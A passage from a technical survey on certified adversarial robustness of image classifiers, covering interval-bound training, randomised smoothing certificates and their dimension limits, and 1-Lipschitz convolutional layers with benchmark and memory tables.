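At the two smaller radii, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly ahead. SABR tends to have higher clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, the best certified accuracies of all four methods are within one point, and plain IBP produces the network with the highest clean accuracy. Using attacks in training has therefore added little at this radius. The distance networks' certified accuracy of 40.06% is still well above that of all four methods.

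The search chose settings that fit this pattern. SABR's τ was 0.3 to 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.01 to 0.03 at 2/255. On Tiny ImageNet, both τ and MTL-IBP's α were close to 0.001, the smallest value the search allowed, so even less interval training might work better there. Keeping some weight on the clean loss, which later researchers had dropped, helped IBP and CROWN-IBP.

All these accuracies are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is common. They repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The fronts were then worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255, although training on fewer images may explain part of the drop. They also found standard deviations of up to half a point between runs that differed only in random seed, so smaller differences between methods could be due to the seed alone.

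### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, changes the adversarial term of MTL-IBP's loss and keeps the IBP term. It first trains a teacher network with PGD, then trains a student with the same architecture to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones.

This gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.8 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", the student's ideal margin between them is log 8, or about 2.1. The usual adversarial loss instead keeps falling as the margin grows. The teacher adds little memory because only its weights are needed, with no gradients, optimiser state or stored activations.

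AD-CERT reached 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% on Tiny ImageNet. Melis and colleagues describe these as the best results for ReLU networks, but they compared them mainly with the figures from *CTBENCH*. AD-CERT leads the retuned MTL-IBP networks by less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and trails them by 2.5 points on Tiny ImageNet. AD-CERT may improve with equally thorough tuning, which Melis and colleagues avoided because complete verification takes so long.

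They also compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, De Palma's 2026 method, in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 5.4 points higher in the same setup. However, both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-DIST reached 59.80% in this comparison, compared with 64.60% in De Palma's own experiments.

Training a network to be certifiable still lowers its clean accuracy considerably. At 8/255, the teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy and the student 53.69%. But the verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten test images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

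### Verification time and image size

Combining intervals with attacks moves much of the computation from training to verification. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues took an average of 47 seconds to verify each test image for MTL-IBP, 52 for SABR and 7 for IBP. Verifying the ten or so networks on each method's front took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 for SABR, while the searches that trained 300 networks per method took 237 and 227 hours, respectively.

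Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced verification time to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 for SABR. Certified accuracies fell slightly, but most of the same networks still ranked as the best. Kaulen and colleagues recommend designing training methods that make networks quick to verify instead of allowing ever longer time limits.

Verification also needs more memory as images grow. α,β-CROWN processes subproblems in batches, which Kaulen and colleagues made as large as their hardware allowed. For CNN7, a batch held 1,024 subproblems on CIFAR-10 but only 16 on Tiny ImageNet, which has four times as many pixels and 20 times as many classes.

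The images in these benchmarks are at most 64×64 pixels, about a twelfth of the input values in a standard ImageNet image. De Palma and colleagues also trained on ImageNet shrunk to 64×64, at a radius of 1/255. MTL-IBP reached 20.15% clean and 12.13% certified accuracy, and Exp-IBP reached 22.73% and 13.30%, compared with 14.79% and 9.54% for the best earlier method, SortNet. Because branch and bound takes so much computation, they ran it only on networks with α of at least 0.05, and they suspect smaller values would give better results. Training memory would allow larger images, but verification already restricted the choice of networks at this size.

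## Randomised smoothing, which certifies by sampling noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids the long verification runs of the interval methods because it never computes bounds inside the network. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes a majority vote and derives a certificate from the vote shares alone. It therefore works with any classifier, including large networks for full-size ImageNet photographs. However, each certificate has a small chance of being false. The certificate also gives an ℓ2 guarantee, which implies only a weak ℓ∞ guarantee when images are large.

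Lécuyer and colleagues (2019) introduced smoothing as a certified defence in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. They borrowed their inequalities from differential privacy, which limits how much the output of a randomised calculation can depend on one part of its input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

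### From vote shares to a radius

An ordinary network f serves as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the class that f is most likely to choose:

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c has the highest probability.

Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps its prediction under every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

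R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The certificate covers only g, so a tiny perturbation may still change f's prediction.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. A perturbation of length t moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by t, and some copies may land where f chooses the other class. Nothing is known about f except that class A gets 90% of the votes in the original cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, class A loses the most votes if its region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. To leave 90% of the cloud on A's side, this boundary must lie 1.28σ from x. After the move it is only 1.28σ − t away,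 so A's share is at least

Φ(1.28 − t/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. With σ = 0.5, the share is still at least 61% at t = 0.5, and it reaches 50% at t = 0.64.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave a second proof that also covers many classes. It showed that Φ⁻¹ of any class's vote share, as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. A perturbation of length t can therefore lower the winner's value and raise any rival's by at most t/σ each, so the two values cannot meet before t = R. This limit on sensitivity comes from the noise and holds for any network weights.

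No larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone. For any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues constructed a base classifier that has the same vote shares but whose smoothed prediction changes under that perturbation. Lécuyer's formula gives a radius of only about 0.20 in the example above. For a particular network, even the better formula can greatly understate the radius within which the smoothed prediction stays the same. Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier whose smoothed prediction is the same everywhere, although its certified radius at one point is arbitrarily close to zero.

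### Estimating the vote shares

The exact vote shares of a neural network are out of reach, so the program estimates them:

1. It classifies 100 noisy copies of the image and takes the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count, because they decided which class became the candidate.
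3. It computes a lower confidence limit for p_A from the count. The chance that this limit is too high is at most α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, the program uses 1 minus the limit as p_B, which reduces the radius to σ × Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise it abstains.

With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the lower limit is 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius is about 0.55. Step 4 assumes all the remaining votes could go to a single rival class. Cohen and colleagues found that this is close to what usually happens.

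A finite sample also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the highest lower bound the program can place on p_A is α^(1/n). The table gives the maximum radius for α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Largest radius | At σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
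| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the certifiable radius than the one before, with the gain falling from 0.96σ at the top of the table to 0.54σ at the bottom. Certifying a larger radius therefore usually requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which describes a rival method, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes significantly more noisy copies. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because when the vote is unanimous, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius. When 90,000 of 100,000 copies vote for the same class, the same reduction hardly changes the radius, even without extra copies. However,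 no finite number of copies can reduce the chance of error to zero.

### What training and certification need

The certificate holds however f was trained, but smoothing an ordinary network usually works badly. On a 224×224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical Euclidean length of 97, nearly 200 times the radius of 0.5 that it can help certify. If a network was trained only on clean photographs, its training data contained nothing like these noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives the same explanation for why smoothed classifiers perform poorly when their base networks cannot handle noise.

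Lécuyer's group and Cohen's group therefore trained f on noisy images with the usual cross-entropy loss, adding fresh noise to each image every time they used it. Cohen's group also found that training with a different σ from the one used for certification lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise in training seemed to do more harm than too much.

Training on noisy images needs the same memory as ordinary training plus one random number per input value, or 0.6 MB for a full-size ImageNet image, because it stores no intervals or extra rows. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on full-size ImageNet in about three days using four RTX 2080 Ti cards.

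Certification is much slower. With 100,000 copies per image, one such card took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. At that rate, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 64 days, so Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 of them. A certified accuracy near 50% on that sample has a standard error of about two percentage points.

The number of copies does not affect peak memory, because the program can classify 100,000 copies in batches of 32 and keep only the vote counts. It also does not need to store activations, because certification computes no gradients. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the copies are independent, so multiple processors can share the work.

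A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy. The program abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker could exploit this by looking for a perturbation that nearly ties the vote. It can lie just inside the true robust radius of g, where g's prediction does not change but the program may abstain.

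Certification still takes many passes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it usually requires tens or hundreds of thousands of copies. It also mentions an earlier method that searches for a smaller sample size for each image while limiting how much certified radius the image can lose.

### Adversarial training for the vote

Training with noise prepares a network for random changes, but a certificate needs a large majority of the noisy copies to get the same label. Salman and colleagues therefore combined noise with adversarial training in SmoothAdv. They search for a perturbation that makes the smoothed classifier fail, then train on noisy copies of the perturbed image.

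The attack raises the loss

−log(average probability of the correct class over m noisy copies).

Cohen and colleagues had tried a similar attack that averages the losses of the copies instead, but it was ineffective. The two losses can differ a lot. If one copy gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Averaging the two copies' losses gives 1.20, because the copy with probability 0.1 dominates. The first loss depends on the average probability over the noise, which is closer to what decides the vote.

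Each of the T attack steps and the final weight update needs a forward and a backward pass on m noisy copies, so the work per image is about m(T + 1) times that of training on one noisy copy. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues used up to eight copies and ten steps, or 88 times the work, and found that more copies tended to give higher certified accuracy. On ImageNet they used one copy and one or two steps. Training there took up to six days on four V100 cards, compared with two days for training on noise alone.

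If the program processes all m copies together, it also stores m times as many activations. It can avoid this by processing one copy at a time and adding up the results, because the gradient of the attack's loss is the sum of the copies' gradients divided by the sum of their probabilities, with the sign reversed. Memory use then stays close to that of ordinary training.

Salman and colleagues tested another gradient estimator that uses only forward passes through the network. It multiplies each copy's probability by the noise in that copy and averages the results. This saves time and memory, but the resulting attack was weak, probably because the estimates vary too much from sample to sample.

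On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58%, and to 63% with extra training data. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy. It attacks the classifier's prediction on a single image, whereas the certificate depends on predictions across noisy copies of that image.

### Removing the noise before classifying

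The base classifier can also consist of two networks, one that removes the noise and one that classifies the result. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put specially trained denoisers in front of existing classifiers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced these denoisers with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to reverse the gradual addition of Gaussian noise.

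A diffusion model expects a particular mixture of image and noise at each of its steps. At step t, it scales the image by √α_t and adds noise with variance 1 − α_t, where α_t falls as t increases. Carlini and colleagues find the step that matches the noise used for smoothing by solving

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

For σ = 0.5, this gives α_t = 0.8. The program multiplies the noisy image by √0.8, runs the denoiser once at that step, and classifies the result. The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so the program halves the certified radius to express it on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

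Image generators normally repeat the denoising step many times, but a single step worked better here. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step already has all the available information about the image, and that later steps add noise again and fill in details that may be wrong. A single step also saves several hundred passes for each noisy copy.

For ImageNet, "(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" uses a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, without training either further. Certified training therefore needs no memory, although other researchers had already used large resources to train both models.

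The table compares the three sets of ImageNet results. Each cell lists clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each of 500 images, as did Salman and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies of each of 1,000 images.

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67%, 49% | 65%, 56% | 82.8%, 71.1% |
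| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57%, 37% | 54%, 43% | 77.1%, 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 57%, 29% | 54%, 37% | 77.1%, 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 44%, 19% | 40%, 27% | 60.0%, 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44%, 12% | 40%, 20% | 60.0%, 13.1% |

At a radius of 0.5, Lécuyer's original method had certified 16% and the specially trained denoisers 33%. The diffusion model more than doubled the denoisers' 33%, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the denoiser, because Carlini and colleagues also used a much stronger classifier and extra training data, whereas Cohen's and Salman's groups used ResNet-50.

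The diffusion model's advantage shrinks as the radius grows. At a radius of 3.0, it scores below SmoothAdv and well below 23.4%, the best earlier result that Carlini and colleagues list. The smaller sample may explain part of the loss at some radii. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 1.60, so certification at 1.5 requires almost all the copies to receive the same label.

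Further training can adapt the classifier to denoised images. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, it raised certified accuracy from 63.0% to 65.5%.

Smoothing can also outperform bound-based training with the same architecture. Cohen and colleagues trained a small residual network on noisy CIFAR-10 images and smoothed it. At all but the smallest radii, it had higher certified accuracy than the ℓ2-trained networks Wong and colleagues had released with that architecture. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the zeroed filters in Wong and colleagues' networks, which were trained to make a bound tight. Training on noise does not constrain the weights in this way. However, certificates from smoothing hold with high probability, while Wong and colleagues' are deterministic.

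### The input dimension returns in the ℓ∞ norm

The formula for R does not contain the number of input values d. For an ℓ∞ guarantee, however, the whole ℓ∞ ball has to fit inside the certified ℓ2 ball. Its corners lie at a distance of √d times its radius, so

certified ℓ∞ radius = R/√d.

The ℓ2 radius of 0.64 from the earlier example guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 3/255 on CIFAR-10, where √d is 55. On ImageNet, where √d is 388, it guarantees only 0.4/255, less than half a brightness step.

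This conversion can still give good results at small radii. On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, where Salman and colleagues reached 68.2% certified accuracy and 86.2% clean accuracy. Their certified accuracy is slightly above the 66.04% of the convolutional network in the 2026 verification benchmark, but they chose the best of all their networks, some of which had used extra training data. At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. Their best certified accuracy at 1.75 was 25%, well below the 40.06% of the ℓ∞-distance networks.

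On full-size ImageNet, they reported 38.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.5. The best interval-based network of De Palma and colleagues certified 13.30% at the same radius on images shrunk to 64×64. Smoothing therefore performs clearly better on this task, despite the loss from converting ℓ2 radii to ℓ∞.

A more careful conversion would not remove the factor √d. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian noise, the vote shares certify an ℓ2 ball and nothing outside it. They suspected that other noise might suit other norms. A simple classifier shows why this is difficult for ℓ∞. Suppose f depends only on the average brightness of the image and chooses class A if it is below some threshold. With independent noise of standard deviation σ on each input value, the average has a standard deviation of only σ/√d. If A has 90% of the votes,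 the threshold is 1.28σ/√d above the image's own average, so brightening every value by slightly more than that changes the prediction. By the central limit theorem, nearly the same calculation holds for independent non-Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. Vote shares alone cannot rule out that f is such a classifier.

Four papers from 2020 made this limitation precise:

- Aounon Kumar and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assumed independent, identically distributed noise from a broad class of distributions. They proved that the largest certifiable ℓp radius falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) for p > 2. For ℓ∞, the rate is 1/√d.
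- Avrim Blum and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution that gives a guarantee for every base classifier. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius ε and a fixed gap between the top two vote shares, the noise on 99% of the pixels must have a standard deviation that grows at least in proportion to ε√d.
- Greg Yang and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, considered methods that use only the vote shares. In high dimensions, these cannot reach useful certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii above the order of 1/√d.
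- Jamie Hayes, in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, extended the method to ℓp norms for every whole number p and found that the certifiable radius vanishes as p increases.

These results concern certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the observed votes, so they do not show that large images are impossible to certify in the ℓ∞ norm. The 1/√d rate also assumes that the noise on each pixel stays the same, but Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. If a classifier first averages each 2×2 block of pixels, the noise in the averages has half the original standard deviation. Doubling the side of the image therefore allows twice the σ and twice the ℓ2 radius with the same predictions. Since √d also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

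Averaging a 224×224 image down to 32×32 in this way would allow a σ of 3.5 instead of 0.5. If the top class received 90% of the votes, the ℓ∞ radius would be 3/255, as on CIFAR-10. But the classifier would then have to distinguish 1,000 classes using noisy 32×32 images. The σ values in the ImageNet table are no higher than those used on CIFAR-10, so these networks did not get the full benefit of the higher resolution.

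### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Samuel Pfrommer and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general projection than block averaging. It projects each image onto a low-dimensional approximation of the data and adds the noise there. Any part of a perturbation that the projection removes has no effect, so the certified region can have a very large volume. However, the classifier loses any image detail that the projection removes. The region may also contain only a small ℓ∞ ball despite its volume, because it can be long in some directions and narrow in others.

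Dual randomised smoothing, which Song Xia and colleagues proposed in 2024, splits an image with d input values into two smaller images with m and n values, where m + n = d. It smooths each one separately and combines the results. In their analysis, the upper limit on the ℓ2 radius falls as 1/√d for ordinary smoothing and as 1/√m + 1/√n for the dual method. With equal halves, the dual method's limit is 2.8 times as large, but it still shrinks at the same rate as the image grows, and each classifier sees only half of the input values.

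Double sampling, which Linyi Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the full image and collects votes under a second noise distribution. The extra votes rule out some of the worst-case base classifiers but require more passes through the network. Under certain assumptions about how the base classifier behaves under noise, the certifiable ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d, which would keep the ℓ∞ radius constant. Without those assumptions, the certificate is still valid, but the radius may not grow at that rate.

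## Network layers with a built-in sensitivity limit

A network whose layers have a known sensitivity limit gives a deterministic certificate after a single forward pass, unlike randomised smoothing. ℓ∞-distance networks certify robustness in the ℓ∞ norm using fully connected layers. Most other work of this kind uses the ℓ2 norm and convolutions.

### From a margin to a radius

Let Lip be the network's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation δ can then move the vector of logits by a distance of at most Lip × ‖δ‖₂. The most harmful move splits this distance evenly between the top two classes, lowering one logit and raising the other by Lip × ‖δ‖₂/√2 each. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2 × Lip × ‖δ‖₂, and the prediction cannot change within

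radius = margin / (√2 × Lip).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) built a training method around this certificate in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. With logits of 3.1 and 2.4 and Lip = 1, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is 0.49. Papers in this area usually report certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14, which requires a margin of 0.20. Brau and colleagues give the formula for other norms. For ℓ∞, the factor is 2 instead of √2, which matches the 2ε condition for distance networks.

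Finding Lip exactly is NP-hard, but an upper bound is enough. When one function is applied to the output of another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1. The product of the layers' constants is therefore an upper bound on Lip for the whole network.

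The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant, because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 4. Ten such pairs give a bound of about a million. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound about 40 times as large as the steepest slope they could find.

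Shrinking the weights after training does not help, because the margins shrink along with the constant. The constant has to be limited during training. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated Lip at every training step and included the estimate in the loss. Most later methods instead make every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its constant is at most 1, so the product of the layers' constants is also at most 1 at any depth.

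### Why MaxMin replaces ReLU

A 1-Lipschitz layer can shorten the gradient during the backward pass but never lengthen it. If each of 30 layers keeps 90% of the gradient's length, only 4% of it reaches the first layer. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, therefore used orthogonal layers, which preserve length. (Qiyang Li led this work, and a different Li led the work on estimating ℓ1 norms.)

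ReLUs undo this benefit because they block the gradient wherever their input is negative. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) considered networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and an activation function that is ReLU or any other increasing 1-Lipschitz function applied to each unit separately. They proved that such a network must be linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere.

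Such a ReLU network cannot represent even the absolute value |x|. The obvious construction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), needs weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second, each with norm √2. Dividing each layer's weights by √2 to meet the limit gives |x|/2, which has half the slope of |x|.

MaxMin groups units into pairs and outputs the larger value in each pair followed by the smaller. It only reorders values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. A two-layer network with MaxMin can compute |x|. The first layer produces the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin turns it into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the second layer combines the two values into |x| with the weights (1/√2, −1/√2). Both layers' weight vectors have norm 1.

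ReLU's limitations in 1-Lipschitz networks depend on the architecture. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) showed in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that 1-Lipschitz networks with skip connections and ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. For example, the layer x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x|.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

A sensitivity limit does not guarantee useful certificates. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 91.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 0% because its margins were too small. With different loss settings and a larger network, they reached 74.0% clean and 64.3% certified accuracy.

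The most direct remedy is a hinge loss, max(0, √2 × Lip × ε − margin), which falls to zero once an image is certified at radius ε. Tsuzuku and colleagues kept cross-entropy but added √2 × Lip × ε to every incorrect logit, so the correct logit must exceed the others by that amount to remain the largest. GloRo, described by Brau and colleagues, adds a "not certified" class whose logit is the second-highest original logit plus √2 × Lip × ε. This class has the highest logit exactly when the image can't be certified at radius ε.

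Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, subtracted an offset u from the correct logit and divided all logits by a temperature t before computing cross-entropy. They multiplied the result by t. For two classes,

loss = t × log(1 + exp((u − margin)/t)).

With u = √2 and t = 1/4, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.97 for an image with a margin of 0.5, compared with 0.38 under ordinary cross-entropy. At a margin of 2.5, well past the target, the magnitude is 0.01, compared with 0.08. Training therefore concentrates on images whose margins are below the target.

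For a 1-Lipschitz network, an offset of u asks for a radius of u/√2. Prach and Lampert trained the same small CIFAR-10 network with five offsets, scaling the temperature in proportion:

| Radius the offset asks for | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 30.8% |
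| 16 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 28.6% |

Training for a radius of 1 instead of 1/4 lowers clean accuracy by seven points and hardly changes certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, but it raises certified accuracy at a radius of 1 ninefold. Comparisons between Lipschitz networks therefore depend on the loss settings as well as the layers.

### Constraining a convolution

Constraining a fully connected layer is simple. Anil and colleagues used Björck orthonormalisation, which repeatedly replaces the weight matrix W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each step moves the singular values, the factors by which W stretches its principal directions, closer to 1. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Two or three steps are enough during training, and 15 or more are used at the end.

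A convolution on a 32×32 feature map with 64 channels corresponds to a matrix with 4.3 billion entries, which is far too large for this procedure. Orthogonalising only the kernel, flattened into a small matrix, does not work either, because the patches overlap. For example, a one-channel 3×3 kernel with all nine weights equal to 1/3 has length 1 when flattened into a vector, but it triples the brightness of a uniform image.

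One solution constrains the kernel in a way that accounts for the overlap. The other uses the Fourier transform, which splits an s×s image into s² spatial frequencies. If the image wraps around at its edges, the convolution acts on each frequency separately, multiplying its c channel values by a c×c matrix. The layer is 1-Lipschitz exactly when all these matrices are. However, the program must store a matrix for every frequency, so the number of matrices grows with the image size.

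Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, tested seven constructions. Three of them produce or apply ordinary kernels:

- AOL, Prach and Lampert's method, computes PᵀP for a free weight matrix P and divides each column of P by the square root of the sum of absolute values in the matching row. If the columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), it divides them by √2 and √3, and the result stretches no vector. It does shrink some vectors, by up to 59%, whereas orthogonal columns would avoid any loss, so training tends towards them. For convolutions, the kernel convolved with itself takes the place of PᵀP.
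- BCOP, from Li and colleagues, builds a k×k kernel out of tiny orthogonal convolutions. Each one splits the channel values at a pixel into two perpendicular parts, leaves one in place and moves the other to the neighbouring pixel, which preserves the total length.
- SOC starts from a convolution L whose matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses every sign. Its exponential, x + L⋆x + L⋆L⋆x/2 + …, is orthogonal. The program computes five terms in training and twelve afterwards.

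Two work frequency by frequency:

- Cayley layers turn a skew-symmetric matrix A into the orthogonal matrix (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which requires a matrix inversion at each frequency.
- LOT turns any matrix V into V(VᵀV)^(−1/2). It finds the inverse square root with ten steps of Newton's method and keeps every intermediate result for the backward pass.

The last two include a skip connection and an activation function:

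- CPL computes x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. The program estimates ‖W‖ by applying W and its transpose to a vector again and again.
- SLL has the same form but replaces the single spectral norm with separate scaling factors like AOL's.

Li and colleagues proved that orthogonal convolutions fall into separate families, and gradient descent cannot move between them, which complicates training with BCOP. For 2×2 kernels and 64 channels, there are at least 8,450 families. They also showed that with twice as many channels, a single family can represent every convolution BCOP can produce with the original number, but this takes four times as many parameters.

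### Memory formulas

During training, each layer needs memory for the values passing through it and for the calculation that constrains its weights. Prach and colleagues derived the leading terms of both memory requirements. In the table, M = B × s² × c is the number of values in a feature map across the batch, P = c² × k² is the number of kernel weights, and t is the number of inner iterations. The last two columns apply the second formula to a layer with 64 channels and 3×3 kernels, at four bytes per value, with t = 3 for BCOP and t = 10 for LOT.

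| Layer | Values passing through | Weights and their constraint | Second part at 32×32 | Second part at 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | M | P | 0.15 MB | 0.15 MB |
| AOL | M | 5P | 0.74 MB | 0.74 MB |
| BCOP | M | c²kt + c²k³ | 0.59 MB | 0.59 MB |
| SOC | tM (usually 5M) | P | 0.15 MB | 0.15 MB |
| SLL | 3M | 5P | 0.74 MB | 0.74 MB |
| CPL | 3M | P + s²c | 0.41 MB | 13 MB |
| Cayley | (5/2)M | (3/2)s²c² | 25 MB | 1.2 GB |
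| LOT | 3M | 4s²c²t | 0.67 GB | 33 GB |

For one 224×224 image, M is 12.8 MB. AOL's constraint adds almost nothing by comparison, so the layer needs about as much memory as an ordinary convolution. CPL and SLL store three sets of values, as interval bound propagation does. The memory these layers need doesn't depend on the number of classes, whereas CROWN-IBP's memory is multiplied by that number without loss fusion.

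The Cayley and LOT terms grow in proportion to the number of pixels, as activations do, but they have a factor of c² instead of c. At any image size, LOT's constraint on this layer takes as much memory as the feature maps of 2,560 images, and using a smaller batch does not reduce that memory.

### Seven methods on the same time budget

Larger networks and longer training usually raise certified accuracy, so it is hard to tell from published results which layer is better. Prach and colleagues gave every method the same convolutional architecture, MaxMin activations, loss and optimiser. They trained networks of four sizes, with about 1.6, 6.3, 25 and 100 million parameters (the BCOP networks have fewer), for 2, 10 and 24 hours on one A100 graphics card with 80 GB of memory. For each combination of method, size and dataset, they first tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight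 decay, or 12 on the dataset with the largest images.

The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes), Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). The Imagenette crops were 256×256 pixels, slightly larger than standard ImageNet inputs. The table shows the certified accuracy of each method's best network size at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 after 24 hours. The second column shows how many passes over CIFAR-10 the networks of the second-largest size completed in two hours.

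| Layer | Epochs in 2 hours | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 367 | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | 94 | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| SOC | 201 | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| SLL | 353 | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| CPL | 522 | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| Cayley | 70 | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |
| LOT | 11 | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | – |

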